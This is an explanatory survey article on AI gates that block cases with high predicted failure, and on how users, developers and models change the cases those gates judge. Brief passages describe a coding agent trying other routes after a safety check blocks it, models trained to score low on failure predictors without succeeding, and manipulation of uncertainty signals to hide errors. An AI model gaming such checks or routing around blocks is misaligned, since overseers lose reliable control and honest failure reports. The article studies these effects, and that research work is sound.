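# How AI failure predictors change the cases they judge when they control deployment

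## What is a failure-predicting gate, and how can it change the cases it judges?

A failure predictor estimates how likely an AI system is to get a given task wrong, such as answering a question, assessing a loan application or running a command on someone's computer. The estimate, called the failure score (s), ranges from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.3 means a predicted 30% chance of failure. A gate lets the system act only when the score is at or below a threshold (t). Above the threshold, the system refuses, escalates or hands the case to a person. A lower t makes the gate stricter. The operator is whoever sets the gate, retrains it and is responsible for its results.

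An operator will want to know the gate's coverage, which is the share of cases on which the system acts, and the failure rate behind the gate, which is the share of those cases that fail. Both depend on the quality of the score, particularly its calibration, which is how closely scores match outcomes. If the score is well calibrated, 20% of the cases scored 0.2 fail.

These quantities describe a gate together with the cases it receives, and those cases can change in response to the gate. People may rephrase a blocked request or take it elsewhere, companies may adjust their products until they pass, and models may change under training. The gate thus helps make the cases it judges different from those the operator tested it on.

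### From the reject option to AI agents

Long before language models existed, engineers studied classifiers that could decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this "reject option" to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. Chow set out the optimal rule and its trade-offs in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining. For a case with failure probability s, the average penalty is s if the machine answers and c if it declines, so the machine should answer only when s is below c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the rule for two classes with c = 0.2. The machine then answers only when its chosen class has a probability above 0.8, which means a failure probability below 0.2.

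Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds, so an operator could in principle compute it without seeing any outcomes. The calculation is correct when the underlying probabilities are correct, but it would still give the same reassuring figure if they later became wrong.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" and supplied definitions that later work still uses. Their selective classifier has two parts, a function f that answers and a function g that decides whether to accept the case. Coverage is the average value of g, and risk is the average loss on accepted cases. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, this risk is the failure rate behind the gate. Chow had assumed full knowledge of the distribution from which cases come. El-Yaniv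 and Wiener assumed much less and imagined an adversary who sees the learning method and then picks the worst distribution for it. The adversary chooses only once, so every later case comes from that distribution and nobody adapts to the finished gate.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to make a prediction. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot recover the right answer in some region of the input space, perhaps because the inputs lack the information needed to determine it. Novelty rejection applies when a case looks too different from anything in the training data.

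Language models have brought failure-predicting gates into wider use, most simply to decide whether to answer or abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to estimate privately the chance that their answer was right, and to ask an oracle for help if the estimate fell below a stated threshold. The instruction written for GPT-4o hardly worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried twenty paraphrases of the same instruction, and thirteen of them pushed abstention above 80% at the strictest threshold, so wording alone greatly changed how often the model answered.

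A second use is routing, where a hard case goes to a stronger model. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule for a pair of models passes a case on when the stronger model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of the extra call. A score that predicts only the first model's failures can therefore waste money on cases that both models get wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a router that sent each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI kept retraining the router on signals such as users switching models.

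Agents take actions as well as produce text, which raises the question of when they should ask a person first. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) weigh the person's time that an escalation takes against the greater harm of a wrong action. With calibrated estimates, the best failure threshold is the first loss divided by the second, so an operator for whom a wrong action is five times as bad as an escalation should set t at 0.2. The eight models they tested seldom came close to such a rule unaided, and in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its own accuracy. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a compatible result for agents that can escalate partway through a task. The calibration of the agent's running estimate of success bounds the excess loss, and confidently wrong estimates do the most harm. Everyday products already use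 gates on agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that lets a coding agent's safe actions proceed, blocks risky ones and returns control to the user after repeated blocks. For this check, "failure" means a harmful action rather than a wrong answer.

The score may come from the system or from a separate predictor, which researchers call an assessor. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines an assessor as an external model that predicts another system's performance on a task from features of the task, without running that system. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) paired 41 language models, the most accurate of which was a 2024 version of GPT-4o, with simple assessors that used only the text of each question. Most of these assessors were only slightly better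 than chance at ranking successes above failures.

### A gate with a threshold of 0.2

If a calibrated predictor's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.2, the system acts on every case scored 0.2 or less, so coverage is 20%. Those cases have an average score of 0.1, and because the predictor is calibrated, 10% of them fail. With scores spread this way, any threshold t gives a coverage of t and a failure rate of t/2 among the cases the system acts on.

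Out of 10,000 cases, the system acts on 2,000 and fails on 200, which is 10% of the cases it acts on and 2% of all cases. The 10% is the relevant rate for someone who has just received an answer. The 2% is useful for counting total harm, but it is a poor guide to how far to trust an answer, and an operator can lower it simply by making the system act less often. A vendor who quotes the 2% as "the error rate" makes the gate look five times safer than it is for the people it serves. Blocking the other 8,000 cases also prevents 3,200 successes.

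Real gates can do much worse than this one. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) revisits an experiment in which GPT-4 judged 100 of its own plans for rearranging blocks. GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and 54 of the 55 valid ones. Coverage was 92%, and 41% of the accepted plans were invalid, compared with 45% without a gate.

A useful gate needs a score that separates likely failures from likely successes, and calibration alone does not guarantee this. Half of all cases in the example fail, so a predictor that gave every case a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated and would block everything. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, similarly argues that calibration alone cannot repair a bad ranking of cases in systems that abstain. A stricter threshold lowers the failure rate only if the ranking is sound. Doku (2026),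 in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact condition that decisions in any confidence band must be no more accurate, on average, than decisions with higher confidence.

### Why the test result may not carry over

An operator normally gets a figure like 10% by running the system on past cases, applying the gate and counting failures among the cases acted on. With 2,000 such cases, the margin of error is about plus or minus 1.3 percentage points. That margin covers only chance variation among cases from the same source. Samani and Atkeson write that tests before deployment estimate reliability only for inputs like those tested. Formal guarantees computed from a test sample usually also assume that later cases will resemble the tested ones, unless they account for how cases change in response to the gate.

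A gate can perform worse on cases from a new source even when nobody is reacting to it. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their assessors on one set of exam-style questions and then applied them to a different benchmark. The gates could accept a smaller share of cases there at error tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, and the best pairings of model and assessor on the first set were no longer the best on the second. Doku trained a predictor to spot film ratings that a recommender would get badly wrong. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks one of those ratings above an ordinary one, fell from 0.71 on the training data to about 0.62 on three shifted test sets. Some of that fall may be overfitting, since the higher figure comes from data the predictor had already seen.

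A novelty check gives partial protection by blocking cases unlike those in the training data. It should help least against people who want to pass, because a request reworded to get through will tend to resemble the requests that got through before.

### The distribution map

Once a gate is deployed, the new cases depend on it. The distribution map is the function that gives, for each gate an operator could deploy, the cases and outcomes that would follow. Perdomo and colleagues introduced it in 2020, in the work that founded performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research since then.

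Let D₀ be the source of the past cases, D(g) the source once gate g is in place, and F(g, D) the failure rate behind gate g on cases from D. The operator's test measures F(g, D₀), but users experience F(g, D(g)), where the gate both filters the cases and influences which cases reach it. Suppose tightening the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the failure rate on the old cases, to 5%. If users respond to the stricter gate, the operator cannot determine the new rate from the old cases. Retraining on fresh data does not obviously help, since each retrained gate has its own D(g), and the sequence converges only under conditions on how strongly the cases react.

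The map simplifies a good deal. In its basic form, the cases depend on the current gate but not on earlier ones. It also describes the state after everyone has finished adjusting. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, whereas loan applicants may take years to learn how a credit model treats them. The mathematics also often assumes that people can react to a model's exact parameters, when in practice they see little beyond its decisions.

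A bigger weakness is the lack of measurements. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Researchers instead specify the map as a formula or add an assumed reaction to a fixed dataset. The theory of how gates and cases interact is therefore much better supported than any estimate of the reaction's size.

### Users, developers and models

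Users can change the mix of requests. In the running example, if everyone with a case scored above 0.2 stops asking, the failure rate among acted-on cases stays at 10%, but coverage rises from 20% to 100%, and failures rise from 2% to 10% of all cases. If users instead start handling the easiest cases themselves, and the only acted-on cases left are those scored between 0.1 and 0.2, the failure rate among acted-on cases rises to 15%. As long as the scores stay calibrated, no change of mix can push that rate past 20%, because no acted-on case carries a higher risk than that.

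The predictor may not stay calibrated if the mix of cases changes, though. A score of 0.1 is an average over cases that the predictor cannot distinguish. For example, half of them might fail 5% of the time and the other half 15%. If the riskier cases come to make up more than half, more than 10% of the cases scored 0.1 will fail, even though no individual case has changed.

Users can also change the score by rewording a request. Supplying a missing detail can lower both the score and the real chance of failure, which counts as improvement, whereas gaming lowers the score without changing the chance of failure. Users sometimes want a high score instead. The router that OpenAI described took explicit intent into account, such as "think hard about this" in the prompt, so a user who wanted the slower model had a reason to make a request sound difficult. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish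 and Susnjak, 2025) describes a similar case in medicine, in which a patient who knows that "high-risk" people get extra follow-up care may exaggerate symptoms at discharge.

Developers write the templates that wrap each user's request, so a single edit can reword every request a product sends. They may also replace the AI system behind the gate, which directly changes the link between score and outcome. The requests read as they did before, but each one's chance of failure has changed, so a score fitted to the old system's mistakes no longer matches the new system's. Rabanser shows that someone can also abuse this link deliberately, by manipulating a model's uncertainty signals to hide errors or deny service while its accuracy stays high.

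Models change mostly through training. If training rewards a model for getting past a gate, the model may learn habits that correlate with low failure scores, whether or not they also correlate with success. Pacchiardi and colleagues bar assessors from using the model's answers, partly to protect the assessors from this kind of manipulation. A gate can also change its cases faster, without any training. When the check that Anthropic describes blocks an action, the coding agent usually tries another route, so the next action the check judges depends on its previous decision.

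A gate can also change whether a case fails when no one is trying to pass it. In Kehrenberg and colleagues' lending example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to people with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. An AI gate could have a similar effect if people stopped checking answers because the gate had let them through. Errors that they used to catch would then count as failures.

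### Drift that would have happened anyway

Cases also change for reasons unrelated to the gate. Fybish and Susnjak call these changes exogenous, and those caused by a deployed model endogenous. In a hospital, an ageing population is an exogenous change, while patients arriving at different times because of an automated triage system is an endogenous one. Either kind can alter the cases themselves or the relation between a case and its outcome, so the two may look identical in the operator's logs.

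A gate's effect is the difference between the cases that arrive with it in place and those that would have arrived over the same period without it. Comparing this year with last year doesn't isolate that effect, because cases also change for other reasons. Suppose the failure rate among the cases a gate approves rises from 10% to 14% in a year, and would have reached 13% on a similar stream where the gate's decisions were recorded but not enforced. Three of the four points are then drift, which would have happened anyway, and one is a response to the gate. The distinction matters because an operator can correct for drift by refitting the score to recent cases, but refitting also gives users, developers and models a new gate to respond to.

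## What does rephrasing do to the error rate behind the gate?

A user who expects the gate to block a request can reword it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the user gains if the system acts and how much effort the rewording takes. Strategic classification is the study of this trade-off. One of the simplest formulas for the distribution map comes from this field, and it assumes that everyone does whatever is best for them under the current rule.

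### The best response to a threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models classification as a game between two players. The first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs. The second sees the rule and may alter an input before submitting it, with a cost function that both players know. The paper's opening example is a school that admits pupils partly on the number of books at home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody will read. In the model, applicants who already pass change nothing, and the others make the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted, provided the cost is less than the value of acceptance.

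Suppose a failure-predicting gate lets the system act when the failure score is at or below a threshold t. A user gains v when the system acts, and lowering the score by d takes effort k × d, measured in the same units as v. A user whose score s is above t has no reason to go below t, since t already passes and going lower takes more effort. Moving to t takes effort k(s − t), so the user does it only if k(s − t) is less than v, that is, if s is less than t + v/k. The ratio v/k is the user's reach. Users whose scores are above t but within reach of it move exactly to t, and everyone else keeps their original score. If v is 1 and k is 10, the reach is 0.1.

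Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, studied a classifier that declines borderline cases, with costs that rise with the square of the change. This different cost formula changes how far people will move, but everyone within a fixed distance of the acceptance point still moves exactly to it.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a threshold is the best kind of rule when costs are "separable". In the simplest case, each input is assigned a number, and changing one input into another costs the increase in that number, or nothing if the number falls. The costs above have this form, with lower scores assigned higher numbers, so a more elaborate rule would not sort the requests more accurately. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that such costs are unrealistic, because for any two inputs the change in at least one direction must be free. The objection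 applies to requests, since a user could turn a request for a poem into a request for a tax calculation at no cost if the two had the same score. Hardt and colleagues also proved that with more general costs, even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard.

The model also makes the usual assumption that users know the rule. Hardt and colleagues argue that operators shouldn't count on keeping it secret, since outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. Still, the best response is better read as what well-informed users would do than as a forecast of what most will do.

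### When users can lower a score by 0.1

In the earlier example, with evenly spread scores and a threshold of 0.2, the system acted on 2,000 of 10,000 requests and failed on 200 of them, or 10%. If every user has a reach of 0.1, rephrasing lowers the scores of the 1,000 requests between 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.2, and coverage rises from 20% to 30%.

If the users are gaming the predictor, rewording doesn't change a request's chance of failure. The 1,000 newcomers had an average score of 0.25 before rewording, so 250 of them fail. With the original 200 failures, that makes 450 in 3,000 cases, or 15%. An operator who trusts the scores will expect only 400 failures, or 13.3%, because the original 2,000 cases have an average score of 0.1 and the newcomers now all score 0.2.

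If the users are improving their requests, the newly admitted requests really have a 20% chance of failure. Then 200 of them fail, which brings the total to 400 failures and the failure rate to 13.3%, as the scores predicted. An operator who promised a 10% failure rate has still broken that promise, because the 10% was an average over cases with scores from 0 to 0.2, and every newly admitted request scores at the top of that range.

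With evenly spread scores and a reach of r, coverage becomes t + r. The failure rate behind the gate is (t + r)/2 under gaming, the same as if the operator had raised the threshold by r and nobody had reacted. Under improvement the rate is t(t/2 + r)/(t + r), which is also the average score under gaming. For a threshold of 0.2:

| Reach | Coverage | Average score, and failure rate under improvement | Failure rate under gaming |
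|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 13.3% | 15.0% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 16.0% | 25.0% |

Gaming can push the failure rate past 20%, but improvement cannot, because it keeps the scores calibrated. The gap between the last two columns is r²/(2(t + r)), so it is tiny when the reach, r, is small and grows quickly as r increases. At a reach of 0.05, the scores are off by half a percentage point, so an operator would need a very large sample to notice.

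The error is easier to find at the threshold, because all the gamed requests sit there. Among cases scored 0.2, 25% fail instead of the predicted 20%, and 1,000 such cases would be enough to tell those rates apart. With real users, some gamed requests will score below the threshold, which spreads the miscalibrated cases over lower scores and makes them harder to spot.

Gaming is a problem whether the operator's goal is to follow Chow's rule or to meet an average failure rate, but improvement is a problem only under the second goal. Under Chow's rule, answering a request right at the threshold has the same expected loss as declining it, so a thousand improved requests with a risk of exactly 20% do no harm, even though they raise the average failure rate. Answering a thousand gamed requests with a true risk of 25% each does slightly more harm than declining them.

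The size of the effect also depends on how the scores are spread, because rephrasing only lets in cases that were just above the threshold. If the scores cluster near 0 and 1 instead of being evenly spread, rephrasing that can lower a score by up to 0.1 lets in very few new cases, and the failure rate barely changes.

### Why telling gaming from improvement is a causal question

To classify a rewording as gaming or improvement, the operator has to compare its outcome with what would have happened to the original request, which the logs normally don't contain. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) bases its definition on this comparison. A rule encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise the true outcome on average, and gaming otherwise.

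The running example is a software company that screens applicants partly on contributions to open-source projects. Records of past applicants could show the same correlation between contributions and skill whether contributing builds skill or skilled people simply contribute more. Applicants who respond to the rule by contributing more will look better in both cases, but they become better engineers only if contributing builds skill.

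A failure predictor can pick up the same kind of correlation. Suppose that long, detailed requests failed less often in its training data. The detail may have helped the system, or people may write in more detail about tasks they understand well, which were easier to begin with. Adding detail lowers the predictor's score in both cases, but it lowers the real chance of failure only in the first. The predictor can be perfectly calibrated on past requests in either case.

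Miller and colleagues show that a score can encourage improvement even if it isn't built only from features that cause success. They describe a rule that rewards only a symptom of quality but still encourages improvement, because changing the symptom together with a real cause of quality is easier than changing the symptom alone. A score that rewards a clear summary of the task might work this way. The summary itself may do nothing for the system, but users may find it easier to write one after thinking the task through, and the thinking helps. What a rule encourages therefore depends on how hard each change is for people, as well as on what causes success.

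Miller and colleagues' main theorem concerns a procedure that, for any set of variables and costs, either finds a rule that encourages improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Someone who knew which variables were directly linked, but not which way the causation ran, could find every direction by using the procedure once per link. The proof assumes that changing a cause in the right way can always improve its effect. Observational data alone cannot generally settle causal directions, so log analysis cannot replace such a procedure. Miller and colleagues add that the theorem does not prove the task impossible, because experiments can often answer causal questions.

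An operator who has kept both versions of a request can often run the AI system on each and compare the failures, whereas an employer cannot hire the same person both with and without the extra open-source work. The comparison requires some way to judge the results, and it is riskier for an agent whose actions are hard to undo. It can also make a rewording look better than it is if the rewording changed the task. For example, a user who wanted a full analysis of a contract may settle for a summary that the gate lets through. If the summary succeeds, the rewording looks like an improvement even though the user got less than they first asked for.

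In the worked example, the failure rate rises from 10% to 13.3% if every newcomer improves and to 15% if every newcomer games. Two-thirds of the worst-case rise therefore comes from the arrival of more marginal cases, and only the remaining third depends on whether newcomers improve or game.

### Trying again until something passes

Users who don't know what lowers the score can keep trying different wordings until one gets through. Suppose 20% of requests would fail however the user words them. On any one try, the gate passes 10% of those and 90% of the rest, and its errors are independent from one try to the next. After one try at each of 10,000 requests, the gate has passed 200 that will fail and 7,200 that will succeed, so 2.7% of the requests it passed will fail.

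Let p be the share of requests that would fail, a the chance that the gate passes one of them on a single try, and b the chance that it passes one of the others. The gate blocks a request that would fail n times in a row with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, so such a request gets through within n tries with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. The same reasoning gives 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ for the others. If everyone tries up to n times and stops on passing, the failure rate behind the gate is

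F(n) = p[1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] / {p[1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] + (1 − p)[1 − (1 − b)ⁿ]}.

With up to five tries, 41% of the requests that would fail get through, along with nearly all the others, and the error rate F(5) is 9.3%. With up to ten tries, it is 14.0%. As n grows, every request eventually passes and the error rate approaches p, which is 20%. The gate then wastes people's time without reducing errors.

The first few tries show where the damage comes from:

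| Try | New passes that succeed | New passes that fail | Failing share of new passes | Failure rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,200 | 200 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 720 | 180 | 20% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 72 | 162 | 69% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 7 | 146 | 95% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 131 | 99% | 9.3% |

The gate is equally accurate on every try, but the mix of requests changes. Most good requests pass on the first try and drop out, so by the third try about 95% of the remaining requests would fail. An operator who tests the gate on single submissions will measure the same a and b as before and may conclude that nothing is wrong. The operator could detect the problem by recording how many times each user has tried.

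The calculation assumes that every blocked user keeps trying. If half of them give up after the first refusal and the rest try up to five times, the failure rate is 6.3% instead of 9.3%.

It also assumes that the gate's errors are independent across attempts, which is the more doubtful assumption. A gate that always gives the same text the same score will block a rejected request again if it is resent unchanged. Different wordings of a request will usually get related scores too, because they describe the same task. At the extreme, rewording never changes the gate's decision, so it always passes the same 10% of the requests that would fail and always blocks the other 90%. If its errors on good requests are equally fixed, retrying has no effect and the failure rate stays at 2.7%.

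In cases in between, each request has its own chance q of passing on a try, and q averages 10% among those that would fail. The share of them that get through within n tries is 1 minus the average of (1 − q)ⁿ. Because (1 − q)ⁿ is convex in q, that average is at least (1 − 0.1)ⁿ, so variation among requests can only reduce the number of bad requests that get through.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) models correlated checks this way, drawing q from a beta distribution, a standard family on the range from 0 to 1. A strongly correlated version of the example uses beta distributions with parameters 0.1 and 0.9 for requests that would fail, and 0.9 and 0.1 for the rest. The failure rate is then 5.1% with up to five tries and 6.2% with up to ten, compared with 9.3% and 14.0% under independence. It still rises towards 20%, but so slowly that a thousand tries would bring it only to about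 12%.

An operator might respond by checking each submission several times. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeating a check on one answer from submitting different answers to the check. A persistent user needs only one submission to pass, but an operator can require each submission to pass a majority of its checks. If errors are independent, requiring a majority of three checks would cut the gate's error rates from 10% to 2.8%, and the failure rate with up to five tries from 9.3% to 3.2%.

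Correlated errors weaken this defence too. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of maths problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of a single call, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. These judges were assessing finished answers, so the figures do not measure how a gate would treat rewordings of one request. They do suggest that an operator cannot assume a gate's errors are independent, whether across users' retries or its own rechecks. If a gate makes the same mistake every time, neither will help much.

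### What happens when a model does the retrying

Researchers have studied repeated tries most closely where a language model generates answers until a verifier accepts one. The verifier, which may be software tests or another model, acts as the gate, but it judges the answer rather than the request.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs for HumanEval, a set of coding problems that comes with a few tests per problem. They used those tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to find out which accepted programs were wrong. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was a fresh draw. Their explanation also accounts for the table above. Models solve easy problems within a few attempts, and the hard problems that remain produce more wrong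 programs that pass.

They also give a simple mathematical model with two kinds of problem, easy and hard. In the values they estimated for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy and Llama solves them 87% of the time, while it solves the other 42% only 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Their formulas imply that 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% of those accepted on the second and 58% of those accepted on the third. With unlimited attempts, 28% of all accepted programs are wrong.

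That limit works differently from the 20% in the rewording example. There, some requests fail however they are worded, so the failure rate approaches the share of such requests. Here, a model that tries again produces a new answer, which may be correct. On a single problem, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong does not depend on the number of attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives that chance as (1 − α)ε/(α + (1 − α)ε), where α is the model's chance of answering correctly and ε is the verifier's chance of passing a wrong answer. The number of attempts matters only because more attempts go to problems where α is low.

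Retries therefore do some good as well as harm, and the balance depends on how bad a failure is. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, even with free computing. When they set the harm high enough, the best number was zero. In the rewording example, a ratio of four makes the second try exactly break even, because 180 extra failures cancel out 720 extra successes, and makes the third try clearly harmful.

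The share of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. All the problems were coding problems with tests written by people. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which simulated verifier errors, found that wrong passes even helped under a fixed budget, because they ended hopeless attempts on hard problems sooner and left more of the budget for problems the model could solve.

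Iyengar extends the analysis to more kinds of task and verifier, and derives an exact formula for when the system submits an accepted answer at random. For a given problem, the chance of submitting a correct answer is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct. More attempts raise the first factor towards 1 but do not change the second, so the success rate levels off.

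Iyengar also found that stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass HumanEval's basic tests. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong, because a stronger model also writes far fewer wrong programs. In the notation above, a better model lowers p and raises a, so an operator who upgrades the system behind a gate should measure both again.

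Retries also change which of a gate's errors matter most. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) points out that when many candidate answers are available, a verifier can reject some correct ones and still be useful, as long as those it accepts are reliable. The same holds for a gate with persistent users. If it passed half of the good requests on each try but only 2% of the bad ones, five tries would let 97% of the good requests through, with a failure rate of 2.4%. But about half of the users with good requests would have to try more than once.

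### Users who stop submitting

Users who dislike a gate's results may also stay away. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) analyses this response for a firm that uses a classifier to screen job applicants. Applicants who pass the screen take an accurate but costly test, and the firm hires those who turn out to be qualified. Applicants do not know whether they will pass the screen or whether they are qualified, but they know the classifier's precision for their group (the share of people it passed who were qualified) because the firm publishes it.

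Suppose a job is worth 1 and the test costs c. An applicant pays c only after passing the screen, so the expected gain from applying is the chance of passing multiplied by (precision − c). This is never negative when the precision is at least c, so people then apply however unlikely they are to pass.

For an AI gate, precision is 1 minus the failure rate behind the gate, and c is the cost of relying on an answer relative to the value of a correct one. Someone with a c of 0.88 will use the system only while that failure rate is at most 12%. Refusals deter nobody in this model, because users lose nothing when refused, but they matter a great deal if writing a request takes effort. With 20% coverage, a 10% failure rate and a c of 0.8, the expected gain from a request is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.8), or 0.02. A user would not make the request if the effort of writing it outweighed 2% of the value of a correct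 answer.

The failure rate can look better when users leave. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 acted-on requests, with 50 failures in one group and 150 in the other. The overall failure rate is 10%. If everyone needs at least 90% of answers to be right and the operator publishes results by group, the second group leaves. The failure rate then halves to 5%, but the system produces 950 successes instead of 1,800.

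If the operator publishes only one overall figure, gaming can drive away users who passed honestly. In the earlier example, gaming raised the failure rate from 10% to 15%. Suppose that half of the 2,000 users who passed honestly have a c of 0.88 and leave, while all 1,000 who gamed the gate stay. The system then acts on 2,000 requests, of which 350 fail, so the failure rate rises further, to 17.5%. That may drive away the next most cautious users.

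A firm's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether people will apply. Horowitz and colleagues derive bounds which imply that, in a group where 24% of people are qualified and c is 0.8, everyone applies if the classifier is at least 94% accurate for that group, and nobody applies if it is less than 76% accurate. Between those figures, two classifiers with the same accuracy can have opposite effects on whether people apply, because one may make its mistakes by passing unqualified people, which lowers precision, and the other by rejecting qualified ones.

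A firm that anticipates these choices can use them to select its applicants. Horowitz and colleagues proved that if every group's share of qualified people is below c, the linear classifier with the highest accuracy among applicants is one that leads only one group to apply. They tested this on two public datasets, simulating applicants' decisions with the rule above. On one, with four racial groups and c at 0.7, ordinary training gave 85.2% accuracy among applicants, and an average of three groups applied. Training that took self-selection into account raised accuracy to 91.1%, with an average of 1.1 groups applying. An operator who retrains a gate only to lower the failure rate behind it has a similar incentive to drive away groups whose requests are harder to judge.

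## How do people respond to refusals, routing and thresholds in practice?

The best-response model assumes that users know the rule and reword a request whenever doing so helps them. Most evidence of how people actually respond comes from chatbots that refuse requests for safety reasons. A failure gate produces a similar message for a different reason, so some of these findings apply to it better than others.

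### How people judge a refusal

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used data from LMArena, a website where people submit a prompt, see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. They fitted a discrete choice model, which infers preferences from the options people pick, to both whether users submit safe or risky prompts and which language model gives them the best response, given that a language model may refuse.

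Proprietary models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more often, so the weaker open-source models could compete for users with risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that forcing all models to follow the same refusal policy could concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models.

A strict failure gate might similarly lead users to take their hardest requests to a less cautious competitor. The gated system's failure rate could then fall while the users who left got worse answers. However, the study predicted the market effects from votes and did not observe customers changing provider. The motives also differ, since a user with a risky prompt may want something that the stricter model could supply but won't, whereas a user blocked by a failure gate may find that the competitor gets the task wrong.

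*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) is closer to the case of failure gates because it separates ethical refusals from technical ones. The stated reason for an ethical refusal is safety, legality or appropriateness, while for a technical refusal it is a lack of information or ability, as when a model without live data declines to give the current price of gold. Pasch trained a classifier to distinguish the two with 88% accuracy and applied it to 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena).

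| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Attempt with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Technical refusals won twice as often as ethical ones but less than half as often as normal answers. Replies that mentioned a limitation and attempted the task anyway did nearly as well as normal answers, so users seem to mind the missing answer much more than the caution. An operator could therefore decide to show a warning instead of blocking, but the system would then be acting on those cases, and its mistakes would have consequences.

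These votes probably overstate how much a refusal annoys someone using a single system, because each voter saw another model's reply next to the refusal. The votes also don't measure correctness, so a confident wrong answer can beat an honest refusal. Pasch did not adjust for differences between the prompts that models refused and those they answered.

The wording of a refusal also affects how people react to it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people online and had each of them rate eight chatbot replies. The researchers gave each participant a harmless or malicious motive for every request, and varied the reply from a flat refusal to a full answer. Among the replies that withheld what the user wanted, people preferred "partial compliance", which gives general information without usable details and never says that it is refusing. It cut negative reactions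 by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The assigned motive made almost no difference to people's reactions.

The participants rated prewritten replies to requests they had not thought of themselves, so the study cannot show whether softer refusals make users less likely to reword their requests. If a failure gate uses partial compliance, users may also not realise that the system has withheld information, and the operator must decide whether a vague answer counts as acting.

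Reactions to refusals may also change with time. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Participants rated the effect of refusals on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), giving an average of 3.49 for the short term and 4.07 for the long term. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced such a refusal, and most of the scenarios they rated came from news reports and online complaints.

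### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two public collections of chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 to measure how a refusal affects whether the user sends another message in the same conversation. Because language models generate text with some randomness, a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Comparing what the two users do next gives an estimate of the refusal's own effect.

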